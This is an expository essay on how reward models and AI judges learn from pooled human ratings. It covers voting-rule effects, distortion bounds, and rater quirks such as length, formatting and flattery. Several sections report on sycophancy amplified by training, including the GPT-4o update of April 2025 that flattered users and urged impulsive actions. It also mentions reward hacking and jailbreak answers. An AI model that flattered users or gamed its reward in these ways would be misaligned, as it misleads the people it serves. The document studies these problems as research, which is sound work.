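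The simplest test is to have raters judge the same items again after a few weeks, without seeing their earlier scores. This follows Hume's advice to read twice and measures the noise in a single rater's verdicts. Suppose a rater comparing two papers slips at random on a fraction *e* of occasions. Two independent attempts will then agree with probability 1 − 2e(1 − e), so 82% agreement implies a slip rate of 10%. Raters who remember their first verdict will seem more consistent than they are. Stability is also not evidence of quality, since an editor who favours famous universities will probably still favour them a month later.

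Another test is to show raters the best available counterargument and have them judge again. A control group should judge again without one, because some verdicts change anyway. If 18% change in the control group and 30% change after the counterargument, the counterargument explains only about 12 percentage points. A third group should read an irrelevant argument of the same length and confidence. If that group changes its verdicts as often as the group shown the counterargument, the raters are yielding to pressure rather than reasons. Surviving a good counterargument is a serious check on a verdict, though a verdict can also survive because the rater is stubborn. The test is only as good as the counterargument, so some researchers use debate or AI critiques to find better ones.

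When raters say a feature shouldn't affect their judgment, a developer can test whether it does by removing or swapping it. Suppose journal editors say that an author's affiliation shouldn't count. The developer can give one group of editors a manuscript under a famous university's name and another group the same manuscript under a small college's name. If the versions are assigned at random and the average scores differ by more than chance would explain, the name caused the difference. This comparison is easier with a model, which can score both versions of every manuscript without remembering the first. Removing the name is less reliable than swapping it, because equipment and self-citations may still reveal the laboratory. Some features, such as length, are hard to change without changing the content. The test also finds only the quirks that somebody thought to look for. An editor who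 sees the result may decide to defend the preference, so a difference in scores isn't enough to show that the preference is a quirk.

In the last test, raters see their own verdict and the model's side by side, each with its reasons, and say which one they now accept. This comes closest to checking a short-distance extrapolation, because raters can say directly whether the model's verdict improves on their own. The display should not reveal which verdict came from the model, and it should sometimes include another person's verdict or a deliberately bad one. A rater who accepts these planted verdicts as often as the model's is deferring or guessing. Even a careful rater may prefer the model's verdict because the model writes better. Having one writer rephrase both sets of reasons would reduce that advantage.

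If developers train only on verdicts that pass these tests, the data will contain few of the close decisions for which an editor most needs help, because verdicts on obviously weak papers pass most easily. Developers could avoid this by keeping the close cases and training the model to report that the raters' verdicts on them were unstable.

Ordinary datasets hold one verdict per rater per item, so they offer little direct evidence on whether reconsidered judgments make better training data. But Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues had people rate conceptual arguments again after discussion, and Carnes and Pier recorded scores before and after mock grant panels met. Discussion did not bring the different panels' scores closer together, however, so some reviewers may have changed their scores only to fit in with their colleagues. A more direct experiment would be to train one model on first ratings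 and another on reconsidered ratings of the same items, then run the side-by-side test on new items with new raters.

### Predicting verdicts and judging well

If a model perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions, it would reproduce their mistakes, such as assuming that division always makes numbers smaller, and we wouldn't call it good at arithmetic. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) use this analogy in *Discerning What Matters* to distinguish predicting moral verdicts from moral reasoning. We can catch arithmetic mistakes with an answer key, but where there is no key, a benchmark that counts matches with human verdicts gives full marks to a model that copies human errors.

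Most benchmarks for moral judgment nevertheless score a model on whether its verdicts match a reference, such as crowdworkers' or experts' answers. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate language models' moral competence. All but one scored the models' verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference. Only 28 checked whether a model was consistent across repeated or similar cases, and only 10 asked whether its verdicts were within reasonable bounds. The researchers argue that matching one group's verdicts is the wrong goal because reasonable people disagree about most moral problems of any complexity. They would instead ask whether a model avoids clearly unreasonable verdicts, gives adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and errs in understandable ways.

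They also want the stated reasons to be the ones that produced the verdict, which none of the 69 papers tested. An AI judge that accepts a paper, citing its methods, but would have rejected the same paper from a small college fails this requirement. Checking for consistency alone would not catch every such fault, because a judge that always favours famous universities is consistent. The judge has to reach the same verdict on cases that differ only in ways that shouldn't matter, and somebody must decide which ways those are.

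Scoring the reasons for a judgment raises the same difficulty as scoring the judgment itself, because there is no answer key. Kilov and colleagues divided moral judgment into five tasks, including identifying the relevant features of a case, weighting them and noticing missing information. They picked the best answer ordinary people gave to each case, and nearly 600 lay assessors compared it with answers from six language models. On 12 published cases, no model did significantly worse than the human answers on any task. GPT-4o did best at identifying relevant features, with an estimated 58% chance of beating the human answer. On 12 new cases that mixed relevant with irrelevant details, three models did significantly worse than the human answers at identifying relevant features, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had about a 41% chance of beating the human answer.

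Those models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. But the experiment shows that a benchmark can overstate a model's judgment by picking out the relevant facts in advance. A summary of a grant proposal could likewise make an AI reviewer's judgment look better than it is.

Professional philosophers also answered the new cases, and the assessors did not rate their answers significantly above those of ordinary people. The philosophers may have reasoned no better, or the assessors may have missed the difference. Hume thought that identifying good critics was a question of fact, but a vote among laypeople may not settle it. The assessors also didn't agree strongly with each other. In the first experiment, an average of 72% chose the more popular answer in each comparison, while random choices would have produced roughly 61% with about 12 assessors per comparison.

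*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) raises a broader doubt about training on preferences. A preference shows which option someone ranks higher, but not the values behind the ranking, and a single numerical score assumes that those values can always be traded off against one another. The standard theory of rational choice requires only that preferences be consistent, so it provides no way to judge which ones are acceptable. The paper proposes aligning each AI system with standards appropriate to its social role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. For a journal, this would mean training a model on what authors, readers and editors can accept as fair editing. Such a standard could forbid an editor from considering an author's affiliation even if she still wanted to after long reflection.

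## What does a model learn when many people's preferences are pooled?

Developers who train a reward model seldom ask raters to reflect on their verdicts. They pool everyone's comparisons into one dataset and fit a single score to it. When raters disagree, fitting that score decides whose preferences prevail, using a voting rule that few developers deliberately chose.

### The Bradley-Terry model

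The Bradley-Terry model, the usual basis for fitting a reward model, gives each item a score, r(a) for item a, and sets the probability that a rater prefers a to b by this formula:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of r(a) − r(b). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and two points 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so only the differences between scores matter.

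A developer fits the model by maximum likelihood, which means finding the scores that make the recorded verdicts most probable. These scores minimise the sum of log(1 + e^−(r(winner) − r(loser))) over all comparisons, where r is an item's score. In a reward model, a neural network computes r from the item's text.

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that all raters perceive the same scale of quality and differ only through random error. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes raters interchangeable and treats their disagreements as noisy observations of a common truth. The assumption is reasonable when raters disagree because of random error, but not when they value different things.

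### Why the scores follow the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a verdict but is missing from the model's inputs. This usually includes the rater's identity, mood and instructions. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, the fitted scores rank items by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an item beats another item drawn at random. The name comes from an eighteenth-century voting rule that gives each candidate a point for every rival a voter ranks lower.

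The proof starts at the best fit, where the model must predict exactly as many wins for each item as the data contain. If it predicted too few, raising that item's score would improve the fit. Against a fixed field of opponents, the model predicts more wins for an item with a higher score. An item with more recorded wins must therefore have a higher score, regardless of which raters supplied those wins. The result assumes unlimited data, comparisons between randomly drawn items, and a score for each item that can vary freely.

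### Five reviewers and three proposals

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of five people choosing among three colours, which works equally well with five reviewers ranking three grant proposals. Two reviewers rank proposal R over G over B, and the other three rank B over R over G. Each ranking contains three pairwise comparisons, so the panel supplies 15 in total.

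| Pair | Reviewers' verdicts | Prediction of the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| R and G | 5 to 0 for R | 82% prefer R |
| R and B | 3 to 2 for B | 58% prefer R |
| B and G | 3 to 2 for B | 78% prefer B |

R has 7 wins, B has 6 and G has 2, so R comes first even though three of the five reviewers prefer B to R. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are 0.31 for R, 0 for B and −1.24 for G. These scores reproduce each proposal's total wins but wrongly imply that most reviewers prefer R to B.

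Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider this a fault. A majority of reviewers rank B first, and it beats each rival head to head, which makes it the Condorcet winner. But R can be defended as a compromise, because nobody ranks it last and two reviewers rank B last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable items. They also report the classic criticism that it can favour bland items over distinctive ones that some people love and others oppose. A funder who wants unconventional research has reason to worry about that.

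The rankings can't settle the matter because they don't record how strongly anyone feels. The same 15 verdicts could come from two very different panels. In one, the three reviewers who put B first might think R is nearly as good, while the other two think B is worthless, so R would satisfy the panel more on average. In the other, the three might think only B deserves money, while the other two see little difference among the proposals, so B would satisfy the panel more on average.

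The reason R wins is harder to defend. If G withdraws, B beats R by three votes to two, though no reviewer has changed their mind about either proposal. A funder might well endorse a compromise on reflection, but probably not one that depends on whether a proposal that nobody ranked first was submitted. B would also win if its applicants submitted a slightly weaker copy that all five reviewers ranked directly below the original, because B would then have 11 wins to R's 9. Near-copies are common when a language model writes the items, because it often phrases one answer in several ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a reweighted loss, developed by Procaccia and colleagues, that gives an item less weight when many similar items surround it, but somebody still has to decide what makes two texts similar.

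Data preparation can also change the winner. Developers often replace the split verdicts on each pair with the majority's verdict before fitting the model, because they assume the minority's votes are noise. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks items by the number of majority contests they win. B wins both of its contests, so it now comes first.

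Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that reviewers who know about the Borda count have a reason to misreport their preferences. If two of B's three supporters had falsely ranked R below G, R would have had only 5 wins, and B would have won with 6.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the Borda count with maximal lotteries, a voting rule that selects a lottery, or set of probabilities over the items, instead of a single winner. One lottery beats another if, on average, more than half of the raters prefer an item drawn from the first to an item drawn from the second. A maximal lottery is one that no other lottery beats. When a Condorcet winner exists, it gets all the probability, so the panel would fund B for certain, whether or not G had applied.

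The maximal lottery is most useful when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose three reviewers rank proposals R, B and G as R over B over G, G over R over B, and B over G over R. Two of the three prefer R to B, two prefer B to G, and two prefer G to R. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows why no set of scores can fit such a cycle. For a Bradley-Terry model to predict a two-thirds majority, the winner's score must exceed the loser's by log 2, about 0.69. The three leads would add up to 2.08, but score differences around a cycle must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three proposals the same score, and a small accident in training can then tip the policy towards one of them. The maximal lottery gives each a one-third chance.

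A larger reward model doesn't remove the problem. Dong and colleagues show that representing items in more detail loses less information about them, but may also give the model more cycles to reconcile. In their experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to a language model. Developers first train a preference model to predict which of two outputs raters would prefer. They then train the language model to win these comparisons against other models, often earlier versions of itself. The goal is an equilibrium, where no other model would beat it more than half the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this method approximates a maximal lottery.

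Maximal lotteries preserve majority preferences and make unresolved disagreement visible, but they can disregard minorities. If 51% of raters prefer one of two proposals, that proposal gets all the probability, however much the other 49% dislike it. Adding exact copies of an item can't change the outcome, but Halpern and colleagues note that adding near-copies can.

### How much satisfaction can be lost

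A developer may care more about how much people value the result on average than about what most of them prefer. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This spares the majority a small inconvenience but deprives poorer students of information they badly need.

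The Borda count misses this because it is, in effect, an average of percentiles. It measures where an item falls in each rater's range of preferences, so someone whose education depends on the information counts for little more than someone with a mild preference. This can also help, since it stops a few people with extreme preferences from dominating the result. If the disagreement is only random noise of the same kind for every item, the Borda count and average utility produce the same ranking. In general, though, no method can reliably recover average utility from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

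Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how large the loss can be. They define a training method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people might get only half the average utility that was possible.

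In their model, each person values every answer between 0 and 1 and makes choices by a Bradley-Terry formula of their own. A parameter β, unrelated to the β in the training objective, sets how closely choices follow values. Someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better answer 73% of the time if β is 1, and 99.3% of the time if β is 5. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

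(β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This is about 1.08 for a β of 1 and 2.53 for a β of 5. The guarantee gets worse as choices become more reliable because, as Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) explain in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, more reliable choices reveal less about the strength of a preference. If a person always picks the better answer, their choices don't show whether it is slightly or vastly better.

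The proof relies on a population whose data look like coin flips. Suppose β is 5 and 2.5% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.01. The minority's strong preference cancels out the majority's weak one, so every pair of answers splits the population 50–50. The special answer is worth about 2.5 times as much on average as any other, but the comparisons don't reveal which answer it is.

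For large β, the bounds are approximately as follows:

| Method | Policy may change freely | Policy must stay close to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible, with one comparison per person | β/2 | β/2 |
| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |
| Standard preference training | between β and a multiple of β² | at least exponential in β |

Nash learning therefore has the best worst-case guarantee available. The exponential result for standard training depends on an unusual mismatch between the answers being compared and the answers the starting model produces. Suppose that nearly all the comparisons involve answer C, but the starting model almost never produces C. The reward model then learns to predict comparisons with C and may rank A and B wrongly. Because the policy must stay close to the starting model, it can choose only between A and B, and the wrong ranking leads it to choose the worse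 one.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (including Haghtalab, who also worked on the original paper) argue that standard training is "a decent utilitarian aligner". They analyse a version that caps the rewards and show that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch, not the method itself. In a representative case, distortion grows roughly as β times B, where B measures the mismatch on a logarithmic scale. If the compared answers come from the starting model, distortion is proportional to β, which is the best possible rate up to a constant factor.

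The reply should reassure developers who collect comparisons of their own model's outputs. It is less reassuring for a journal that wants to use its archive of comparisons between human-written referee reports to train a model that writes quite differently. All these results also treat average utility as the goal, which makes sense for a chatbot whose users are also the raters, but less sense for research grants, which aren't meant to satisfy the reviewers.

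### Keeping the disagreement

Much of the information is lost because raters' identities are discarded and each rater is asked too little. With only one comparison per person, a population that is indifferent between two answers looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, under some assumptions about its structure. The time a rater takes to decide can also indicate how strong the preference is.

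If a system can give different people different answers, it doesn't have to settle every disagreement. Brodkey and colleagues developed a method that trains one policy to do well for each of several overlapping groups. They tested it by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-served group, their method had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. This approach won't help a grant panel, because the panel has to make one decision for everybody.

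Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced distributional preference learning, which predicts a range of scores for each item. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and another predicts the probability of each of several score levels. They tested both on comparisons of chatbot answers. Raters had chosen the more helpful and honest answer in half the data and the more harmless one in the other half, but the comparisons weren't labeled by half. In the mean-and-variance version, the text accounted for 53% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on both halves together, compared with 89% for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone. The lower figure for the combined data was a sign that something besides the text was affecting the verdicts.

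The predicted range is useful when an error would have serious consequences. Siththaranjan and colleagues collected answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one in 25.1% of cases. The version with score levels did so in 13.4% of cases when the researchers judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the standard model. Without this precaution, it preferred the harmful answer in 32.1% of cases, more often than the standard model, so the improvement came from treating disagreement cautiously. The same caution in a grant competition would penalise every proposal that divides reviewers, including the unconventional ones that some funders want most.

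A range of scores shows how much raters disagree but not who disagrees. Gordon, Patel and colleagues address this in *Jury Learning* (2022) by modelling each rater individually. The user specifies a jury, such as six women and six men. The system then repeatedly draws matching raters from the dataset, predicts each one's verdict and combines the predictions. It can also find the smallest change in the jury's composition that would reverse the decision.

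Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries to judge whether comments were toxic. The juries had 2.9 times the dataset's share of non-White members and 31.5 times its share of non-binary members. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. The researchers' system, which models each rater separately, predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on pooled labels. It also predicted the pooled labels better, with an error of 0.27 against 0.41.

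With enough reviews from each person, a funder could use this method to ask how a decision would change if the panel had two more applied researchers. People could still dispute the choice of jury, but the funder would have to make that choice openly.

### Enforcing voting rules

Pooling can fail even when everyone agrees. If every reviewer prefers one proposal to another, the reward model should give the preferred proposal a higher score, and it would if each item's score could be adjusted independently. But a real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters, so a change that improves one comparison can worsen another. In 2024, Ge and colleagues proved that a linear reward model, which scores an item by a weighted sum of its features, can reverse a unanimous preference.

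Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that the same problem affects some models that are more flexible, including simple neural networks of any fixed width greater than one. These models still have limited flexibility, and comparisons of a common type, or between items with very different features, have more influence over how it is used. For instance, if most comparisons in a grant dataset are between ambitious and cautious proposals, the model may learn mainly about ambition. It could then score a proposal below a slightly more ambitious one, even if every reviewer prefers the less ambitious proposal because it is clearer.

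Hollender and Kraiczy's remedy is to change the data. A linear model respects unanimity if the comparisons cover every combination of feature differences evenly and all the differences have the same size. Developers can easily rescale the differences, but covering the combinations evenly may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting more. Under these conditions, the model can still go against the majority's preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is always bad, because under strict majority rule, a shift in support from 49% to 51% would switch the model from one group's values to another's.

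*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) writes unanimous and majority preferences as constraints that the scores must satisfy. But when majority preferences form a cycle, no scores can satisfy all the constraints, so the developer still has to decide which preferences to give up.

### Considered and careless verdicts

Every method described here takes the raters' verdicts as given. Suppose one of the three reviewers who ranked B first had only skimmed the proposals, and would have preferred R to B after reading them properly. R would then beat B by three votes to two, and the maximal lottery would move all its probability from B to R. But the vote for B in the dataset doesn't show how carefully the reviewer read.

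Averaging more verdicts reduces the effect of random carelessness, but not the effect of a shortcut that the raters share. Distributional preference learning won't detect such a shortcut either, because it relies on disagreement between raters, which a shared shortcut doesn't create. A developer could leave careless raters off the jury or give more weight to competent ones, but would first need evidence beyond the votes to identify them. Using a method that respects unanimity doesn't prevent the error either. If all five reviewers prefer a weak proposal because it comes from a famous university, the method must also rank that proposal higher.

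## Which habits of raters do models copy?

No method of pooling ratings removes the shortcuts that raters share, so developers have to find and correct them separately. A shared shortcut is a quirk only if the rater would disown it once someone pointed it out, so the rater's reasons matter. Preferring long referee reports because they catch more errors is reasonable, but a rater who still prefers the longer of two reports that make the same points probably has no good reason.

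### Six suspects

**Length.** Longer texts often contain more, so a fair test of length bias must hold the content fixed. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models correct answers to school mathematics problems, each paired with an incorrect answer. Each correct answer had a concise version, averaging 171 words, and a padded version, averaging 477. A model unaffected by length would pick the correct answer equally often in both versions. An older reward model picked it far more often when it was padded. Several newer models picked it more often when it was concise, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

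**Formatting.** Headings and lists help people follow instructions, but they can break up an argument that needs connected prose. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) found that on LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots, answers with headings, lists or bold type had a win rate 19 points higher after correcting for length. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) found that one leading reward model favoured lists in how-to guides but not across a broad mix of requests. That preference seems sensible, and a blanket penalty on lists would remove it.

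**Confident tone.** Confidence is informative if the writer has grounds for it. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also preferred a wrong answer without a hedge to the same answer with one. An AI judge with this habit would mark down a referee for admitting that part of a paper is outside her field.

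**Agreement with the reader.** Researchers test whether models agree with a user's mistakes, which they call sycophancy, because agreeing with someone who is right isn't a fault. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a user's wrong suggestion. The models then favored the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), three commercial language models used as judges also preferred flattering versions of answers about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred them about half the time.

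Sensitivity to **order of presentation** is almost always a quirk, since few editors would defend preferring a manuscript because they read it first. Moving the correct option around a list changed the results of Fein and colleagues' reward models by 2% to 28%. Developers can largely cancel the effect in an AI judge by showing it every pair in both orders.

**Prestige cues**, such as a famous affiliation, technical vocabulary or a quotation from an authority, may be evidence of quality but are easy to fake. When Wang and colleagues asked about events that had never happened, the reward model gave higher scores to answers that quoted a named official without a citation. Adding invented details to an answer raised its score by 2.52 points on average, compared with 0.39 for bold type on a general set of prompts. An AI judge preferred the version with invented details in only 16% of comparisons.

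### How a slight lean becomes a habit

A reward model has to predict raters' verdicts from the text of the answers. Length and vocabulary are much easier to detect than sound reasoning. If a feature is more common in the preferred answers, giving it some weight improves the predictions, whether or not the raters cared about it.

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data of four reward models. When only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. The researchers then made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature and showed them to new raters. On the jargon pairs, the reward models disagreed with the majority of raters more than half the time, mostly because they favoured jargon more than the raters did. The original raters may have been choosing expertise, which often comes with jargon, and the reward models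 learned to favour the jargon itself. The five features in the study had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices.

Training can then turn a small preference among raters into a nearly constant one in the model. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, and the starting model writes long answers half the time. The Bradley-Terry model gives long answers a reward that is higher by log(55/45), or about 0.20. If training reaches the optimum of its objective, it multiplies the probability of each output by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one, where r is the reward and β is again the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The odds of a long answer so become (55/45)^(1/β).

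| Price of drifting (β) | Long answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 98% |
| 0.02 | over 99.99% |

The lowest value is realistic, since *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) used a β of 0.02. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, so the change may be smaller. The change still occurs when answers differ in quality, and the percentages stay the same as long as quality varies equally among long and short answers. The policy ends up more extreme than the raters because its training rewards high scores and doesn't reward reproducing the raters' mixture of verdicts.

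Selecting answers by score has a similar effect without any training. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a short or a long answer, the answers differ only in length, and long ones score higher. If a developer samples five answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, it will be short only when all five are short, which happens 1 time in 32.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove more generally that training makes a behaviour more common if outputs with that behaviour have a higher average weight e^(r/β) than outputs without it. A few very high scores r can dominate that average. The change is small if the starting model almost always or almost never behaves that way.

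Researchers tested whether reward models score agreement with a user above correction, using questions to which the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger sample produced more agreement on those questions and less on the others, so stronger optimisation amplified whichever tendency the reward model already had.

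Some habits of reward models don't come from raters. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models inherit some of their values from the language models they are built on. Wang and colleagues found a reward model that scored some answers higher when three spaces separated the words, which raters are unlikely to have wanted. Developers should check that raters share a model's habit before attributing it to them.

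### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Researchers had linked sycophancy to raters well before it caused a public failure. Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities, as Shapira and colleagues recount. The study also found sycophancy in several commercial assistants, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback could make answers more convincing without making them more accurate, a result Wang and colleagues cite.

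On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day. OpenAI first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's user forum.

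OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The model did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and chose to trust the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision, added sycophancy tests and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the user data looked good.

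A thumbs-up shows that a user approved of an answer at that moment, but not whether they would still approve after learning that the model had flattered them. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people who rate answers to their own questions may also favour an answer that repeats their mistake, while an independent rater might notice the mistake. They predict that training on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts will produce more sycophancy, but they haven't tested this. An author who rates reviews of her own manuscript might likewise favour reviews that repeat her mistakes.

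### How developers find quirks

The most direct method is to change one feature of a text and see whether the model's judgment changes, as in the swap test for author affiliations. A language model usually does the editing, and it may change other things by accident. To reduce this problem, Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote each answer twice, first adding the feature and then removing it, and compared the two rewritten versions. Three people also judged each of 100 pairs per feature, to test whether people shared the models' habits. Overall, the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. A majority of three votes is a noisy standard, so some of the conflict may reflect disagreement among the people.

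Developers can also look for suitable pairs in existing data. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses comparisons in which people preferred the shorter answer and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much formatting. A reward model that relies on length or formatting will get many of these wrong. Using existing pairs avoids artificial edits, but the answers also differ in content.

Movva and colleagues automated the search for features worth testing in preference data. They converted each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then described each difference using about four of 32 learned features. A language model named the features from examples, and a regression estimated how strongly each predicted the raters' choices.

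Across seven datasets, these features predicted raters' verdicts with 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance. Some preferences conflicted between datasets. For instance, Reddit users favoured jokes and informal language, while raters in two other datasets disliked them. Pooling these datasets may average out differences that depend on the setting. The features are only correlated with the verdicts, so a developer still has to edit some answers to test whether a feature influences the verdict.

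Wang and colleagues searched a reward model directly for biases. A language model compared high-scoring and low-scoring answers and proposed features that might explain the difference. The researchers tested these features by editing answers, kept the most promising, and asked a language model for variations on them. They found the triple-spacing bias this way, starting from a typing error in one sampled answer.

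*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. Each explanation names a feature. If the explanation is right, adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower its score. The researchers trained the explainer to prefer explanations that passed both tests. For one reward model, 48% of its explanations passed, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's. Because about half still failed, even a plausible explanation needs testing before anyone acts on it.

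In another reward model, He and colleagues found six suspicious habits:

- padding an answer with repetition
- using polished, expert-sounding language
- restating the user's situation
- adding neighbouring topics that nobody asked about
- using stronger wording than the evidence supports
- adding precise ranges of uncertainty

A range improves an answer if it is based on data, but an invented range only makes the answer look careful.

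### Remedies and their side effects

The simplest way to discourage long answers is to subtract points for each word. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with penalties of different sizes. The largest penalty reduced the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, or word pieces. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Training without the penalty changed neither. The model probably saved space by dropping its hedges, a change the reward model also favoured. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, so that test alone would not have revealed the damage.

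A correction can also look successful because the developer measured the wrong thing. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method that reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original. This bias would affect training because a policy learns from comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

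The researchers also prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem to another feature. The difference may appear only in what the policy writes after training. None of the 30 published works on correction they surveyed included enough evidence to tell which had happened. They recommend training or selecting with the corrected reward model, then checking the resulting answers for changes in length, confidence and sycophancy.

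Another remedy is to balance the training pairs so that long answers win as often as short ones, but this can overcorrect. If long answers really are better in 60% of pairs, the developer must discard many pairs in which the long answer deserved to win. A reward model that can partly recognise quality will then learn that, between two answers of similar quality, the longer one is more likely to lose. Fein and colleagues report that developers had curated the data for the newer reward models to remove the preference for length, and that several of those models penalised longer answers.

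Fein and colleagues instead edit the reward model's internal states. They average the difference between its states for padded and concise answers to find a direction associated with length, then remove that direction before the model calculates a score. On general prompts, this reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. Accuracy on a broad benchmark fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method also reduced the penalty for uncertainty, but it failed on sycophancy, because removing agreement with users who were wrong also removed agreement with users who were right, or caused other harm.

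Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough reward from agreeing answers that training makes the model no more sycophantic than it was at the start. They prove that this changes the trained policy as little as possible, though they haven't tested it in training. The penalty applies only when the user's belief is false. But if an author believes her manuscript is important, there may be no answer key for checking whether a favourable review is sycophantic.

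Training on edited pairs of answers doesn't need an answer key, but somebody must decide which features to discourage. Bharadwaj and colleagues kept the answer people had preferred and added a suspected quirk to the rejected one. Training on these pairs reduced the reward models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length.

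He and colleagues applied the same approach to the habits their explainer had found. One reward model's score on a test of resistance to reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 77.8%. An equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 74.8%, so more than half of the gain didn't depend on targeting those habits. The same was true of the other two reward models.

### When raters defend the habit

These remedies can do harm if the raters don't consider the habit a mistake. On Bharadwaj and colleagues' edited pairs, people preferred lists about as often as the reward models did. Training the models against lists raised their disagreement with people from 12.6% to 17.3%. Training against flattery raised it from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the models had already favoured flattery less than people did. If people still defend their preference for lists after reflection, a model that shares it has learned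 something they value.

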